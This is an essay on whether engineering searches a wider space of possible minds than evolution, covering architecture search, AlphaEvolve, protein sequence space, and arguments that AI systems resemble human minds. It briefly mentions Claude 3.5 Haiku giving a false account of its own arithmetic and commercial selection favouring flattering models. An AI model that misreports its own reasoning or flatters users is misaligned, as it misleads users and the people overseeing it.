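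The map of animals and machines has the most striking pattern. Living things spread over a wide range of agency, while artificial systems cluster at high computation and low agency. Agency here has an unusual meaning. Solé and colleagues define it as how much a system's own choices matter for its continued existence, and they write it as

A = |∂J/∂π|

where π is the system's policy, or way of choosing actions, and J is how far it can expect to stay from death or breakdown, added up over some period. A rabbit that runs from foxes may live for years, and one that ignores them may be dead in a week, so J changes a great deal with π. A chess program that plays badly loses the game but is still there the next day. People can copy it, pause it or restart it, and they set its goals.

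The low agency of machines follows almost directly from this definition, so we learn little from the gap about how machines think. We also learn little about coordination, since a program could be excellent at reaching and keeping agreements while having nothing at stake in its own survival. The gap may not be permanent. If companies keep an AI model running only as long as customers like it, its behaviour affects whether it continues to exist, and selection among AI systems could then move them along this axis.

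Solé and colleagues conclude that engineering is far from matching the power of evolutionary search among living, embodied agents. That counts against the view that Dai's wider search has already happened in every direction. But the machines on the map combine a lot of computation with very little need to keep themselves alive, which no animal does. So engineering and evolution have each reached parts of the map that the other has not.

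### Empty because impossible, or empty because nobody has been there

An empty region on such a map may contain designs that can't exist, or designs that no search has found yet. Solé and colleagues give both explanations. They say the gaps among minds without neurons are possible forms of cognition that neither evolution nor engineers have realised so far. In their conclusions, however, they say the gaps on all three maps reflect deep constraints and trade-offs.

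The clearest way to show that something evolution never produced was still possible is to build it. For most of the history of computing, no machine combined complex cognition with rich conversation, so that part of the map of human–AI pairs was largely empty. Large language models then filled it within a few years. Researchers have also made xenobots, small living robots built from animal cells that no lineage of animals ever produced. José Halloy and colleagues built robots that real insects accepted as members of their group, creating a mixed society that evolution had never produced. The robots could change the group's decisions even when they were in the minority.

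Evolution's failure to build a kind of mind is only weak evidence that it can't be built, because the obstacle may lie in biological materials. An animal that has to forage couldn't feed a brain that uses 20 kilowatts, but a computer on an electricity grid can easily draw that much power. Nerves are also too slow for a mind that extends over a kilometre and has to react within a second, while optical fibre is fast enough. In other cases, biological materials would have been good enough, but there was no series of useful intermediate steps for evolution to follow. No known animal communicates by radio, and one likely reason is that a faint transmitter is no use until another animal has a receiver.

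Merging is harder to classify. Natural selection never enabled people to pool what they know by joining their brains, for several reasons. People store what they learn in connections that differ from one brain to the next, so there is no matching part to exchange. The immune system also attacks foreign tissue, and partial merging would probably have killed both people. These obstacles come from how animals are built, and slime moulds, which are built differently, avoid them. By contrast, a change of materials would not settle the conflict between Dai's paperclip and staple maximisers.

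## Do engineers search more widely than biological evolution did?

Engineers avoid many of the handicaps of living bodies, but they try far fewer designs than natural selection did. Dai's premise that engineers search more widely therefore depends on how they choose what to try next.

### How engineers move through design space

Most AI developers rely on gradient descent. The usual kind of AI model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculations whose results depend on numerical settings called parameters. Training starts from random parameters. A computer runs the network on some examples, measures the error, and works out for each parameter whether a slightly higher value would raise or lower that error. It then adjusts all of them at once, following the rule

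θ_new = θ − η∇L

where θ is the list of parameters, L is the error, ∇L is the list of slopes (how steeply the error rises with each parameter) and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. A network with a billion parameters gets a billion separate corrections at every step. Natural selection gets much less information from a rabbit, which either leaves offspring or doesn't, with no indication of which gene was to blame.

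In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with about 1.3 billion parameters in this way on about 87 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles fell to 15.74, which means it was about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely ones, compared with tens of thousands for an untrained network.

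Gradient descent changes only a network's parameters. Neural architecture search automates the choice of architecture, the plan of how the network's parts connect. In the classic version, people list the possible parts, and a program assembles networks from the list, trains each one and uses the scores to decide what to assemble next. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained 12,800 networks this way. An enlarged version of one of the best misclassified 3.65% of the images in a standard test, about the same as the best human designs of the time.

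The program could only pick parts from the menu. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) criticises conventional automated methods for treating the search space as fixed. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designs both the starting network and the menu, and a conventional search then runs within that menu. The agents in *Agentic Discovery with Active Hypothesis Exploration for Visual Recognition* (2026) are given no starting design and no menu when they look for image-recognition networks.

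Evolutionary algorithms copy natural selection more directly. They keep a population of candidates, alter some of them, score the results and breed from the best. The alterations used to be mostly random, but in Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) a language model writes them. A person supplies a complete starting program, which can be crude, and a second program that scores solutions. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program as the parent, shows it to the language model along with some other good attempts, and asks for an improvement. It then runs and scores the new program and stores it with the rest.

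AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), attributes the discovery to a chain of 15 mutations. The same system sped up one part of the calculations for training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut their training time by 1%. Natural selection has also improved its own machinery for copying and mixing genes, though not deliberately.

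*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. The researchers mostly had it evolve programs that search for a solution, so that one slow call to the language model could start a search through millions of candidates that used little computation. On one simple problem, beating the published record cost a few dollars in language model fees. But AlphaEvolve sometimes struggled when the score didn't improve gradually as candidates got closer to a solution. Natural selection has similar difficulty producing abilities whose intermediate steps don't help.

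Developers have since given AI agents more of the work of a research group. Liu and colleagues used this approach to produce the model with 1.3 billion parameters. They assigned backgrounds in different disciplines to 16 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and had them propose changes to an existing architecture. Other agents reviewed the proposals and wrote the code. In 80 rounds the team trained 63 candidates. The best one added a second, simpler memory to the original and beat it on every kind of test at the larger scale.

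Google DeepMind has also used teams of agents to design programs for quantum computers. According to Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026), they cut the computing resources needed to run a circuit for studying nuclear fusion by a factor of up to 11.8. The teams conferred every four hours. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026) describes a shared wiki where teams posted their dead ends as well as their verified solutions. Biological evolution has no such record for later organisms to consult. A quantum circuit is not a mind, but Liu and colleagues' agents searched for AI architectures in a similar way.

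### The searches side by side

| | Biological evolution | Gradient descent | Research by people and AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of step | Usually a small change to inherited DNA | A tiny change to every parameter at once | Anything from one number to a new program |
| Working intermediates | Every ancestor had to survive and breed | None has to be useful, but the error has to fall overall | Unnecessary where somebody can plan ahead |
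| Reuse of parts across lineages | Common in bacteria, rare in animals | None during a training run | Routine |
| Objective | Leaving descendants | A score that developers choose | A score that developers choose and can revise |
| Material | Living cells | The parameters of one architecture | Any software that available chips can run |
| Speed | Twenty minutes to decades per generation | Seconds or less per step | Minutes to months per trial |
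| Cost per trial | Food for one organism | One step of a training run | Cents to more than $100 million |
| Number of trials | About 10^30 bacteria alive at any time | Thousands to millions of steps per model | Dozens to thousands of candidates per search |

Engineers' biggest advantage over evolution is probably that they can plan ahead. An engineer who knows that ten changes are useful only in combination can make them all at once, and can build a radio transmitter and its receiver together. This advantage shrinks when nobody can predict what a change will do. AI researchers often can't tell whether a new architecture will work until they have trained it, and in those cases they have to proceed by trial and error, as evolution does.

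Engineers can also take a part from one line of designs and put it in another. Natural selection has done this occasionally. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, in *AI Is Evolving*, give the example of bacteria and archaea combining to form complex cells. But no lineage of birds could acquire the octopus's eye. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovered, Not Designed*, tested this kind of transfer by running five evolutionary searches on related recommendation tasks. Whenever one search found an improvement, the others retrained their own models with it. The average best gain in ranking items for users was 8.97%, compared with 7.01% when the searches ran separately.

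On two of the five datasets, however, the isolated searches did better. Sharing may sometimes pull every search towards the same idea. Peng and colleagues tried to prevent this in another part of the project, where they searched for language model designs using small samples of the training data. They hid the results of the final, full-scale tests from the searches so that a few early successes wouldn't steer them all to similar designs.

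The choice of objective matters most for coordination. Natural selection could favour coordination only as far as it helped organisms leave descendants. A developer can reward it directly, for example by scoring AI agents on what their whole group gains. Finding a good scoring rule takes work, though. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions.

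The score also determines which designs a search finds. When Liu and colleagues rewarded only the prediction of text, their agents found an architecture that did much better on one text test (a perplexity of 46.40 against 52.33, where lower is better) but worse on the other three measures. A quick test can also exaggerate an improvement. On the quick retrieval test that guided the main search, the winning design scored 50.0% and the original 28.9%, but on the full test they scored 29.8% and 25.8%. A developer who rewards agents for success in a simple bargaining game may similarly get agents that are good at the game but only slightly better at bargaining in other settings.

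Engineers search quickly. *ArchAgent* (2026) describes AI agents that designed rules for what a chip should keep in its fast memory. Within two days, their design ran 5.3% faster than the previous best on one set of workloads, and overall the agents made such gains three to five times faster than human developers had. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, built a prototype in which an agent edits a training program, trains a model for five minutes, and keeps or undoes the edit. One machine could run at most 288 trials a day.

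Natural selection has still run far more trials. Testing AI designs takes a lot of computing. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, a complete search for language model designs took thousands of hours on AI chips. When they trained every candidate on all the data, each search completed only 14 rounds. Screening candidates on small samples first allowed 100 rounds with the same amount of computing, and the best gain in accuracy rose from 0.92% to 2.48%. A search with thousands of candidates would still be tiny by biological standards. If engineers search more widely than evolution did, it is because they can start in different places and make better-informed changes.

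### Selection among AI systems

Selection among AI systems is a separate search from deliberate design, because it can produce results nobody aimed for. Karpathy's *The space of minds* (2025) compares the pressures that shaped animal minds with those on language models. Animals had to stay alive, compete for status, and keep track of friends and enemies. Language models learn to imitate human text and then to collect rewards for solving problems. Companies also test them on large numbers of users and favour versions that people return to every day. Karpathy thinks this "commercial evolution" produces a mind that "deeply craves an upvote from the average user".

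Imitating text and collecting rewards are both forms of training, so they belong to engineering search. The user tests are closer to selection among AI systems. A company shows two versions to different groups of users and keeps the one that does better. Somebody still chose what to measure, but a flattering model can win such a test even if nobody at the company wanted one, so selection can lead to designs that no engineer was looking for.

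Variation, inheritance and success all take unusual forms among AI systems. Developers produce most of the variation by releasing competing models and new versions, and users add to it by adjusting models whose parameters are public. Inheritance can be exact, as when someone copies a model's file, or loose, as when a company reuses a published architecture or trains a new model on an old one's answers. A model can therefore pass on what it has learned, and one model may have many parents. Customers and the companies that choose models for their products do much of the selecting. A model that loses doesn't have to go extinct, because its developer can keep the file and bring it back years later.

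Selection can sometimes create abilities without a designer. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika describe an experiment at Google that began with a pool of random 64-byte strings. A computer repeatedly picked two strings, joined them, ran the result as a program, split it, and returned the halves to the pool. After a few million rounds, strings appeared that could copy themselves, although no scoring rule rewarded copying.

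The market for AI models can't search through millions of random trials, because each model costs too much. Buyers can only choose among the variants that developers and users make, and most of these start from similar data. So for now, commercial selection probably reaches fewer kinds of mind than engineering does. That could change if AI agents begin to copy and alter themselves cheaply, without people approving each change.

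### What proteins suggest about unexplored designs

No one can count how many possible minds evolution tried, but biologists have estimated how many possible proteins it tried. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and life mostly uses 20 kinds of them. A chain of 100 amino acids has 20^100 possible sequences, or about 10^130.

*How much of protein sequence space has been explored by life* (Dryden, Thomson and White, 2008) estimates how many protein sequences life has tried. For the upper limit, the paper multiplies 10^30 bacteria by 10^4 genes each and by 4 billion years, assuming that every gene was unique and changed into a completely new one each year. That gives 4 × 10^43 sequences, less than one part in 10^86 of the possible chains. The lower limit is 4 × 10^21.

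Dryden and colleagues nevertheless concluded that life has plausibly explored all the proteins that matter. They argued that most positions in a protein can hold any of several amino acids without affecting how it works. If it mattered only whether each amino acid attracts or repels water, there would be only 2^100, or about 10^30, chains of 100 amino acids to try, and the upper limit is far higher than that. But they also say that life at the upper limit would have tried every chain of 100 made from three types of amino acid. There are about 5 × 10^47 of those, more than ten thousand times the limit.

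In *Descent from a common ancestor restricts exploration of protein sequence space*, Isakova, Streltsova and colleagues (2026) studied how widely existing proteins are spread. For thousands of protein families, each descended from a single ancestral protein, they counted how many pairs of sequences lie within a given distance of each other. If doubling the distance doubles the number of pairs, the sequences are spread in roughly one dimension, like points along a line. If it quadruples the number, they are spread in roughly two, like points on a surface. The number of dimensions was usually below ten, although for long proteins it could in principle have been in the hundreds.

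In their simulations, harmful mutations and interactions between mutations explained little of this. The main limit was that each family started from one point. They estimated that the number of sequences that could work for DnaA, a protein bacteria need to start copying their DNA, is up to 10^36 times the number that its relatives in one group of bacteria now have. They acknowledge that this is an overestimate, but they still expect the Sun to end life on Earth before evolution can finish exploring these sequences.

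These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because Dryden and colleagues were mainly concerned with the shapes and jobs that proteins can have, while the 10^36 extra versions of DnaA would all do the same job. Counting AI models can mislead in the same way if many of them do the same job.

Designers have also made proteins unlike any in nature. In 2003 Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and colleagues built Top7, a protein of 93 amino acids that folds into a shape nobody had seen in a living thing. It was very stable, so physics can't explain its absence from nature. But Top7 had no function, so it shows only that natural selection missed a workable shape, not that it missed a useful one.

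The protein research supports Dai's premise in one respect. A search that starts from a single ancestor and moves in small steps can leave most workable designs untouched, even after billions of years. Engineers may face a similar limit, because their AI tools for designing proteins learn mostly from natural ones. Isakova and colleagues note that these tools predict well whether a protein will work when it is a few mutations from a natural one, but not when it differs in many places. Language models learn mostly from human writing, so they may also stay close to their starting point.

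The protein analogy fails in other ways. Biologists can count possible proteins using a fixed alphabet of amino acids, but nobody has a comparable alphabet for minds. Protein designers can write out the sequence they want, while AI developers usually choose a training process and find out afterwards what kind of mind it produces. Researchers can test whether a protein folds by examining it alone, but whether a mind coordinates well depends partly on the other minds it deals with.

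### What engineers could explore and what they do explore

The comparison with evolution supports Dai's claim that engineers could explore a much larger region. What they actually build is much less varied.

Part of the reason is hardware. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available machines, even if other ideas are better. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika write that early computers suited neural networks badly because they carried out instructions one after another, and that chips with many processors, designed for video games, later turned out to be ideal. They think today's computers still hold AI back by keeping processing apart from memory, which the brain does not do. A design that needs a very different kind of chip may lose because nobody makes that chip.

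The transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, suits these chips well, and most leading language models are transformers or close relatives. Once an architecture dominates, chipmakers and programmers adapt their products to it, which makes other architectures slower and more expensive by comparison. Automated searches often stay close to existing designs too. Peng and colleagues started their search for language models from a design in the style of Google's Gemma 3. Liu and colleagues kept the depth and width of their network fixed and rejected any candidate that took 1.2 times as long to train per step as the original.

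Using one architecture doesn't necessarily limit engineers to one kind of mind. A bee and a person both think with neurons, and engineers have trained transformers to play chess, predict the shapes of proteins and write letters. Shared training data, public benchmarks and customers are probably a bigger constraint. Developers would have few chances to notice that a model negotiated in a strange but effective way, and they might drop it over a small loss on the standard tests.

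AI agents could explore further from the usual designs, but so far they often need researchers to push them. When Anthropic's Claude searched for better quantum circuits in 2026, it tended to prefer well-known approaches, according to The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study*, so the researchers made it develop several different approaches in parallel. Exame's *Como o Claude encontrou um atalho para a computação quântica* (2026) reports that they also occasionally told it to look more widely when it got stuck on known solutions. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a team of agents without different disciplinary backgrounds found its best design in round 22. The full team, which had those backgrounds, found its best design in round 68, and by the researchers' measure that design improved on the original about twice as much.

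Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, examined 121 runs of systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The most common type of edit was adjusting numbers in an existing program. Changes to a program's basic structure were more likely to raise the score, but the systems made them less often. In a typical run, about 30% of the lines that the system added were identical to lines it had deleted earlier. After 100 rounds of search, the best program was usually only four to six generations away from the starting one. Pelleriti and colleagues also used a standard method to tune the numbers in 15 programs from partway through the runs, and 13 of the tuned programs matched or beat the best program of the entire run.

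Cheaper trials won't necessarily fix this. A company whose costs fall by 90% can test ten times as many designs, but it may spend all the extra trials on small adjustments to the design it already sells, because these are safer and a rival may be making them too. But a company that finds a much better design outside the usual region can gain a large advantage, and others will quickly follow. Before 2017, for example, most systems for translating and generating text used recurrent networks, which read one word after another. Transformers replaced them within a few years.

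## Are the AI systems built so far close to human minds?

Developers train most AI models on similar data, and people wrote most of it. Two essays from 2023 argue that powerful AI will therefore resemble human minds more than the idea of a vast space of possible minds suggests. If the essays are right, engineers could have much better methods than natural selection and still build minds similar to those it produced.

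### Pope's manifold argument

In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), Quintin Pope argues from four premises that Yudkowsky's picture of humanity as a tiny dot in the space of minds is extremely misleading.

1. Thin sets: real things described by a great many measurements usually fill only a thin part of the space of possible measurements, so the size of the space is a poor guide to how much they differ.
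2. Few learning processes: only a few learning processes can produce a powerful mind in real conditions.
3. Little freedom left: minds that come from the same learning process and the same kind of data turn out much alike.
4. Human data: developers will have few sources of data to choose from in the near future, and most of them consist of human text.

The powerful minds that people could build in the near future form a small set, and they are more like us than the size of mind design space suggests.

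Mathematicians call a thin set of this kind a manifold. Natural protein families are similar, since they occupy far fewer dimensions than they could.

For the second premise, Pope lists eleven unusual approaches that researchers have tried, such as networks that edit their own parameters, and says most of them don't work very well. The methods that do work resemble the brain's. Both the brain and the best AI systems learn mainly by predicting what comes next, with a smaller amount of reinforcement learning, in which rewards strengthen the behaviour that earned them. Researchers arrived at this combination while looking for a good way to learn language, without trying to copy the brain. For the fourth premise, Pope points out that much of the training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

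Pope's most striking evidence concerns the third premise. *Low Dimensional Trajectory Hypothesis is True* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2023) reports training an image classifier with 28.5 million parameters by adjusting only 40 numbers. The researchers first trained the network in the ordinary way, adjusting every parameter, and saved the parameters at regular intervals. They then worked out which 40 directions of change best covered the path the parameters had taken, went back to the starting point and trained again, moving only along those directions. The retrained network sorted small pictures into 100 classes with 70.2% accuracy, compared with 68.9% after ordinary training. An earlier version, *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2021), describes the method in detail. Its classifier for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, was a smaller network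 and needed 120 directions.

This result is weaker evidence for Pope than it looks. The 40 directions came from a training run, so nobody could have used them without doing that run first. Each direction is also a mixture of all 28.5 million parameters, and listing all 40 takes more than a billion numbers. A network that started from other random parameters, or learned from other data, would have its own 40 directions. Li and colleagues therefore showed that a single training run follows a simple path, but not how far apart the paths of different runs are. Other work suggests that the few directions that matter may be hard to identify. *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* reports that when researchers confined each training step to the few directions that seemed to dominate learning, the network stopped improving. Those directions were different from the ones Li and colleagues found,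 so the two results don't conflict.

A better test is to compare many networks. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, trained networks in 2,296 configurations to sort small pictures into ten classes. They saved about 151,000 snapshots and measured how far apart the networks' predictions were. A map with three dimensions captured 76% of the pattern of distances, and 50 dimensions captured 98%. The path a network's predictions took during training depended visibly on its architecture and little on the training method. This supports Pope's third premise, but all the networks were learning the same answers to the same questions, which would itself make their predictions more alike. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) reports similar regularities in the parameters of more than 1,200 models,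 but 500 of those were adaptations of a single language model.

Even if the third premise is true, a thin set can stretch a long way, as a one-dimensional road from Lisbon to Vladivostok does. If a mind could take any of ten clearly different positions on each of 40 dimensions, there would be 10^40 combinations. If people also differ from one another on only three of the 40, engineers could vary the other 37, and Yudkowsky's picture of humanity as a tiny dot would be roughly correct. Pope's conclusion requires the set of buildable minds to be small in extent as well as thin, and the experiments on image classifiers don't measure its extent.

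### Cannell's distillation argument

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, bases his argument on the training data alone. He compares training a language model to distillation, a technique for imitating a neural network without seeing its parameters. Engineers collect many examples of the network's inputs and outputs, then train a second network to produce the same outputs. Cannell argues that human brains are also neural networks and that the internet holds an enormous record of their outputs, so training a language model on the internet partly distils human minds. He concludes that such models will think in recognisably human ways, with many of our biases and limitations, and that the width of mind space is "completely irrelevant".

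The conclusion doesn't depend on how many other minds are possible, since a developer who copies something doesn't need to search among them. But a copy made from outputs can be partial. Text leaves out much of how people arrived at what they wrote. A recipe may include the instruction to cook the sauce until it thickens, but not the cook's sense of when to stop. The text also comes from millions of people, so a model trained on it can write as a Quaker or as a con man, and few people can do both equally well.

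AI systems and people also differ in how much experience they learn from. Cannell estimates that a person takes in about 10 billion tokens' worth of thought over 30 years, and that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, may have trained on a thousand times as much. According to Cannell, GPT-4 knew far more than any person but lacked much of an expert's ability to handle unfamiliar problems.

Two minds can be alike in what they know, how they solve problems, what they want, or how they treat others. Minds that are alike in one way may differ in another, as when a poisoner knows as much about drugs as a doctor but wants to harm people. Only social behaviour, such as keeping promises, trusting strangers and punishing cheats, bears directly on coordination, but most of the evidence on AI systems concerns knowledge and problem-solving.

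### Likeness in knowledge

A neural network turns each sentence or picture it processes into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as AI models improve, their representations become more alike, even when one model learns from text and another from pictures. They called this the platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances, because they thought the models were converging on a shared representation of the world. If they were right, a capable AI might come to organise what it knows as we do, even if it never learned from human text.

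Later tests confirmed part of this. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that the usual similarity measures inflate the scores of large models. Models that represent each input with a longer list of numbers look more alike by chance. Deeper models also have more layers (stages of processing), so researchers who report the best match between any two layers have more chances to find a good one. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and measured how much similarity was left.

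They applied the correction to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. The correlation between the language model's ability and the pair's overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45. But better models still increasingly agreed on which items were close neighbours, though not on how far apart they were, and the correlation for agreement on neighbours barely changed, at about 0.85. Two people might similarly agree that a wolf is more like a dog than like a cat, while disagreeing about how big the difference is.

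The dispute continues. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that the correction can remove real similarity because of how it treats the best match between layers, and they regard overall convergence as an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but adds that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

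It matters a great deal for Dai's argument whether AI systems are converging on the world or on human writing about it. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small test. Words on related topics, which often occur near each other in text, had similar representations in three of four language models. Words that mean the same but look different had reliably similar representations in only one. This is better explained by shared statistics of human text than by a shared grasp of meaning. Similarity of that kind might disappear if developers trained models on different text.

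Researchers have also compared language models with brains. They record a person's brain activity during reading or listening, fit a formula that predicts the recording from a model's representation of the same words, and test the formula on new sentences. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) summarises earlier findings that even untrained models predict brain activity to some extent, and that training improves the match. It also reports that larger models do better until they reach roughly human competence in language, after which the improvement levels off.

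The levelling off is some evidence against the idea that models become more human as they improve, though the recordings may be too noisy to show further gains. The method can also mislead, because a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers can find a match between sets of data that have little in common. Gröger and colleagues note that the choice of measure can change which models look most like a brain. The volunteers mostly followed a story while lying in a scanner, so the recordings show little about how people bargain.

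### Likeness in method

Language models often make human mistakes, as Cannell predicted. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compares people and models on everyday problems, such as choosing a word to complete "Ali is BLANK the wagon". Small changes in wording made the same problems easier or harder for both. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) finds that models and people make broadly similar kinds of errors on puzzles, though the order of the material affects models less consistently. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) reports that people and models both sometimes give "sungi" as the plural of the invented word "sungus". But English was the hardest language in that experiment for people, while Catalan was the hardest for models, probably because their training data contained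 less of it.

Some of this likeness may be temporary, since an improving model may be most human-like before it surpasses people. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) tested models on sentences that people often misread, including garden-path sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." Only models of intermediate ability made errors that resembled human ones. Weaker models also failed the easy versions, and the strongest did better than people on most of the difficult types.

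Models also fail differently from people. In a test of digit span, people see a list of digits and try to repeat it. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) describes a set-up that brought models' overall scores closer to people's. When the models made a mistake, their answer had the right number of digits 87% of the time, compared with 55% for people. The models typically repeated the whole list with one digit wrong in the middle, while people tended to leave out part of it.

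AI systems and people can reach similar answers by different methods. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described adding the units and carrying the one, the method taught in school. People misreport their methods too. In a 1970s experiment, shoppers choosing among identical stockings tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, then explained their choice by its quality. The model's false account of its own thinking therefore resembles human behavior, but its way of adding differs from the one taught in its training text.

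Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, looked for differences in method on a larger scale, using 16 language models and 800 reasoning problems. In the layers that take in the problem, the models had an average similarity of 0.875, where 1 would be a perfect match. In the layers after the point where one could predict whether the model would answer correctly, the average was 0.274. They conclude that the models encode problems similarly but reason about them differently. The high figure is probably inflated, since networks with random, untrained parameters scored 0.864. The drop is harder to dismiss, because it appeared in nearly every pair of models.

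These findings weaken Cannell's inference from similar outputs to similar minds. They do less to weaken Pope's claim, which is only that the range of minds is small and shifted towards us.

### How alike the models are to one another

Pope expected people to be spread more widely among near-future minds than one might think, because their life experiences differ greatly while AI systems share much of their data. Several studies support this.

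*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another set, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

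Comparing models' errors with people's is more informative than comparing them with random picking, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people fall for them too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from different companies on 568 forecasting questions. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Combining the forecasts of a group of people can cancel out some of their mistakes, but these three models mostly made the same ones.

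The same thing happened in a test of 15 models on Colombian law (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 2026). Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%.

The evidence is less clear for creative writing. A 2025 study of an "Artificial Hivemind" argued that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that the published evidence didn't establish the study's main claims. The 2025 study had no human answers for comparison, and its test of similarity would often have counted two different ideas as the same. Changing the instructions also made the answers more varied.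 But when Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river.

The similarity among the AI systems built so far supports the claim that engineers have explored few kinds of mind. It doesn't show that those minds are close to ours, because they could resemble one another without resembling human minds.

### Likeness in values and social behaviour

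Pope and Cannell both expect AI systems to learn many human values from data. Pope argues that developers' ability to instil a tendency grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples they have of it, and there are far more examples of people being considerate than of anyone being obsessed with paperclips. But human values differ between societies. When Mohammad Atari and colleagues gave OpenAI's models questions from an international survey of values in 2023, the answers came closest to those of people in the United States and similar countries.

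Survey answers also don't show what produces them. Human values rest partly on innate drives, such as hunger, fear of heights and sexual attraction. In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain for its lessons about AI, thinks a full description of a person's innate drives might take thousands of lines of simplified code, which Cannell found reasonable. They disagreed about which drives are innate. Byrnes believes the desire for status is one of them, while Cannell thinks children learn it early, as they discover how much their surroundings depend on what other people think.

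On Byrnes's view, text describes the desire for status but does not give a model that desire, so a language model could write a convincing speech by a jealous courtier without being jealous. On Cannell's view, an AI that had to get its way among other agents might develop something like the desire for status. Karpathy's contrast between animals that compete for status and models that compete for approval lends some support to Byrnes's view.

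The difference matters for coordination because many human bargains fail over pride. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. People often refuse low offers, although accepting would make them richer. A model trained on human text may also refuse, because it has learned that people do. Refusal would be difficult to change in a person if it depends on an innate sense of fairness or rank, but a developer might be able to remove it from a model with more training if it is only a learned pattern.

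Direct evidence on social behaviour is mixed. In a 2024 study by Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues, OpenAI's chatbots played classic economic games. The newer model usually behaved like some of the many people who had played the same games, and where it differed from the typical player, it was more generous and cooperative. OpenAI had trained the model to be helpful, so the study can't show how a model trained only on human text would behave, but it does show that a modest amount of extra training can move social behaviour away from the human average.

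### Training that moves away from human text

Cannell's argument covers the stage in which a model learns to predict text. When Pope wrote, reinforcement learning was a small addition to that stage, but it has grown since. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on the same scale as its original training on text. A model that learns this way tries many solutions to a mathematics or programming problem, and a program checks which ones are right, so nobody has to show the model how a person would have solved it.

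In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero. DeepSeek started with a model that had learned from text, then trained it further using only automatic rewards, with no examples of human reasoning at this second stage. The model learned to check and revise its own work, as people do. Its written reasoning also became hard to read and switched between languages. Both effects are what one would expect if this training keeps useful methods, whether or not they are human, and does nothing to keep the writing style fixed.

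The board game Go is the clearest case of what an AI system can learn without human data. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, won all 100 games against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A similar network trained on human games was better at predicting human experts' moves but lost to the self-taught one. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human sequences of moves and later abandoned some for sequences that people hadn't played. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, though, unlike most situations in life.

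Synthetic data, which computers generate, is a less certain way to move AI systems beyond human writing. Much of it is text written by another language model that itself learned from human writing. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models lose the rarer parts of the original data. Such training would make AI systems narrower without adding anything new. But data from simulations, or from programs that can check an answer, can contain things that no person has written.

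### How far the objection reaches

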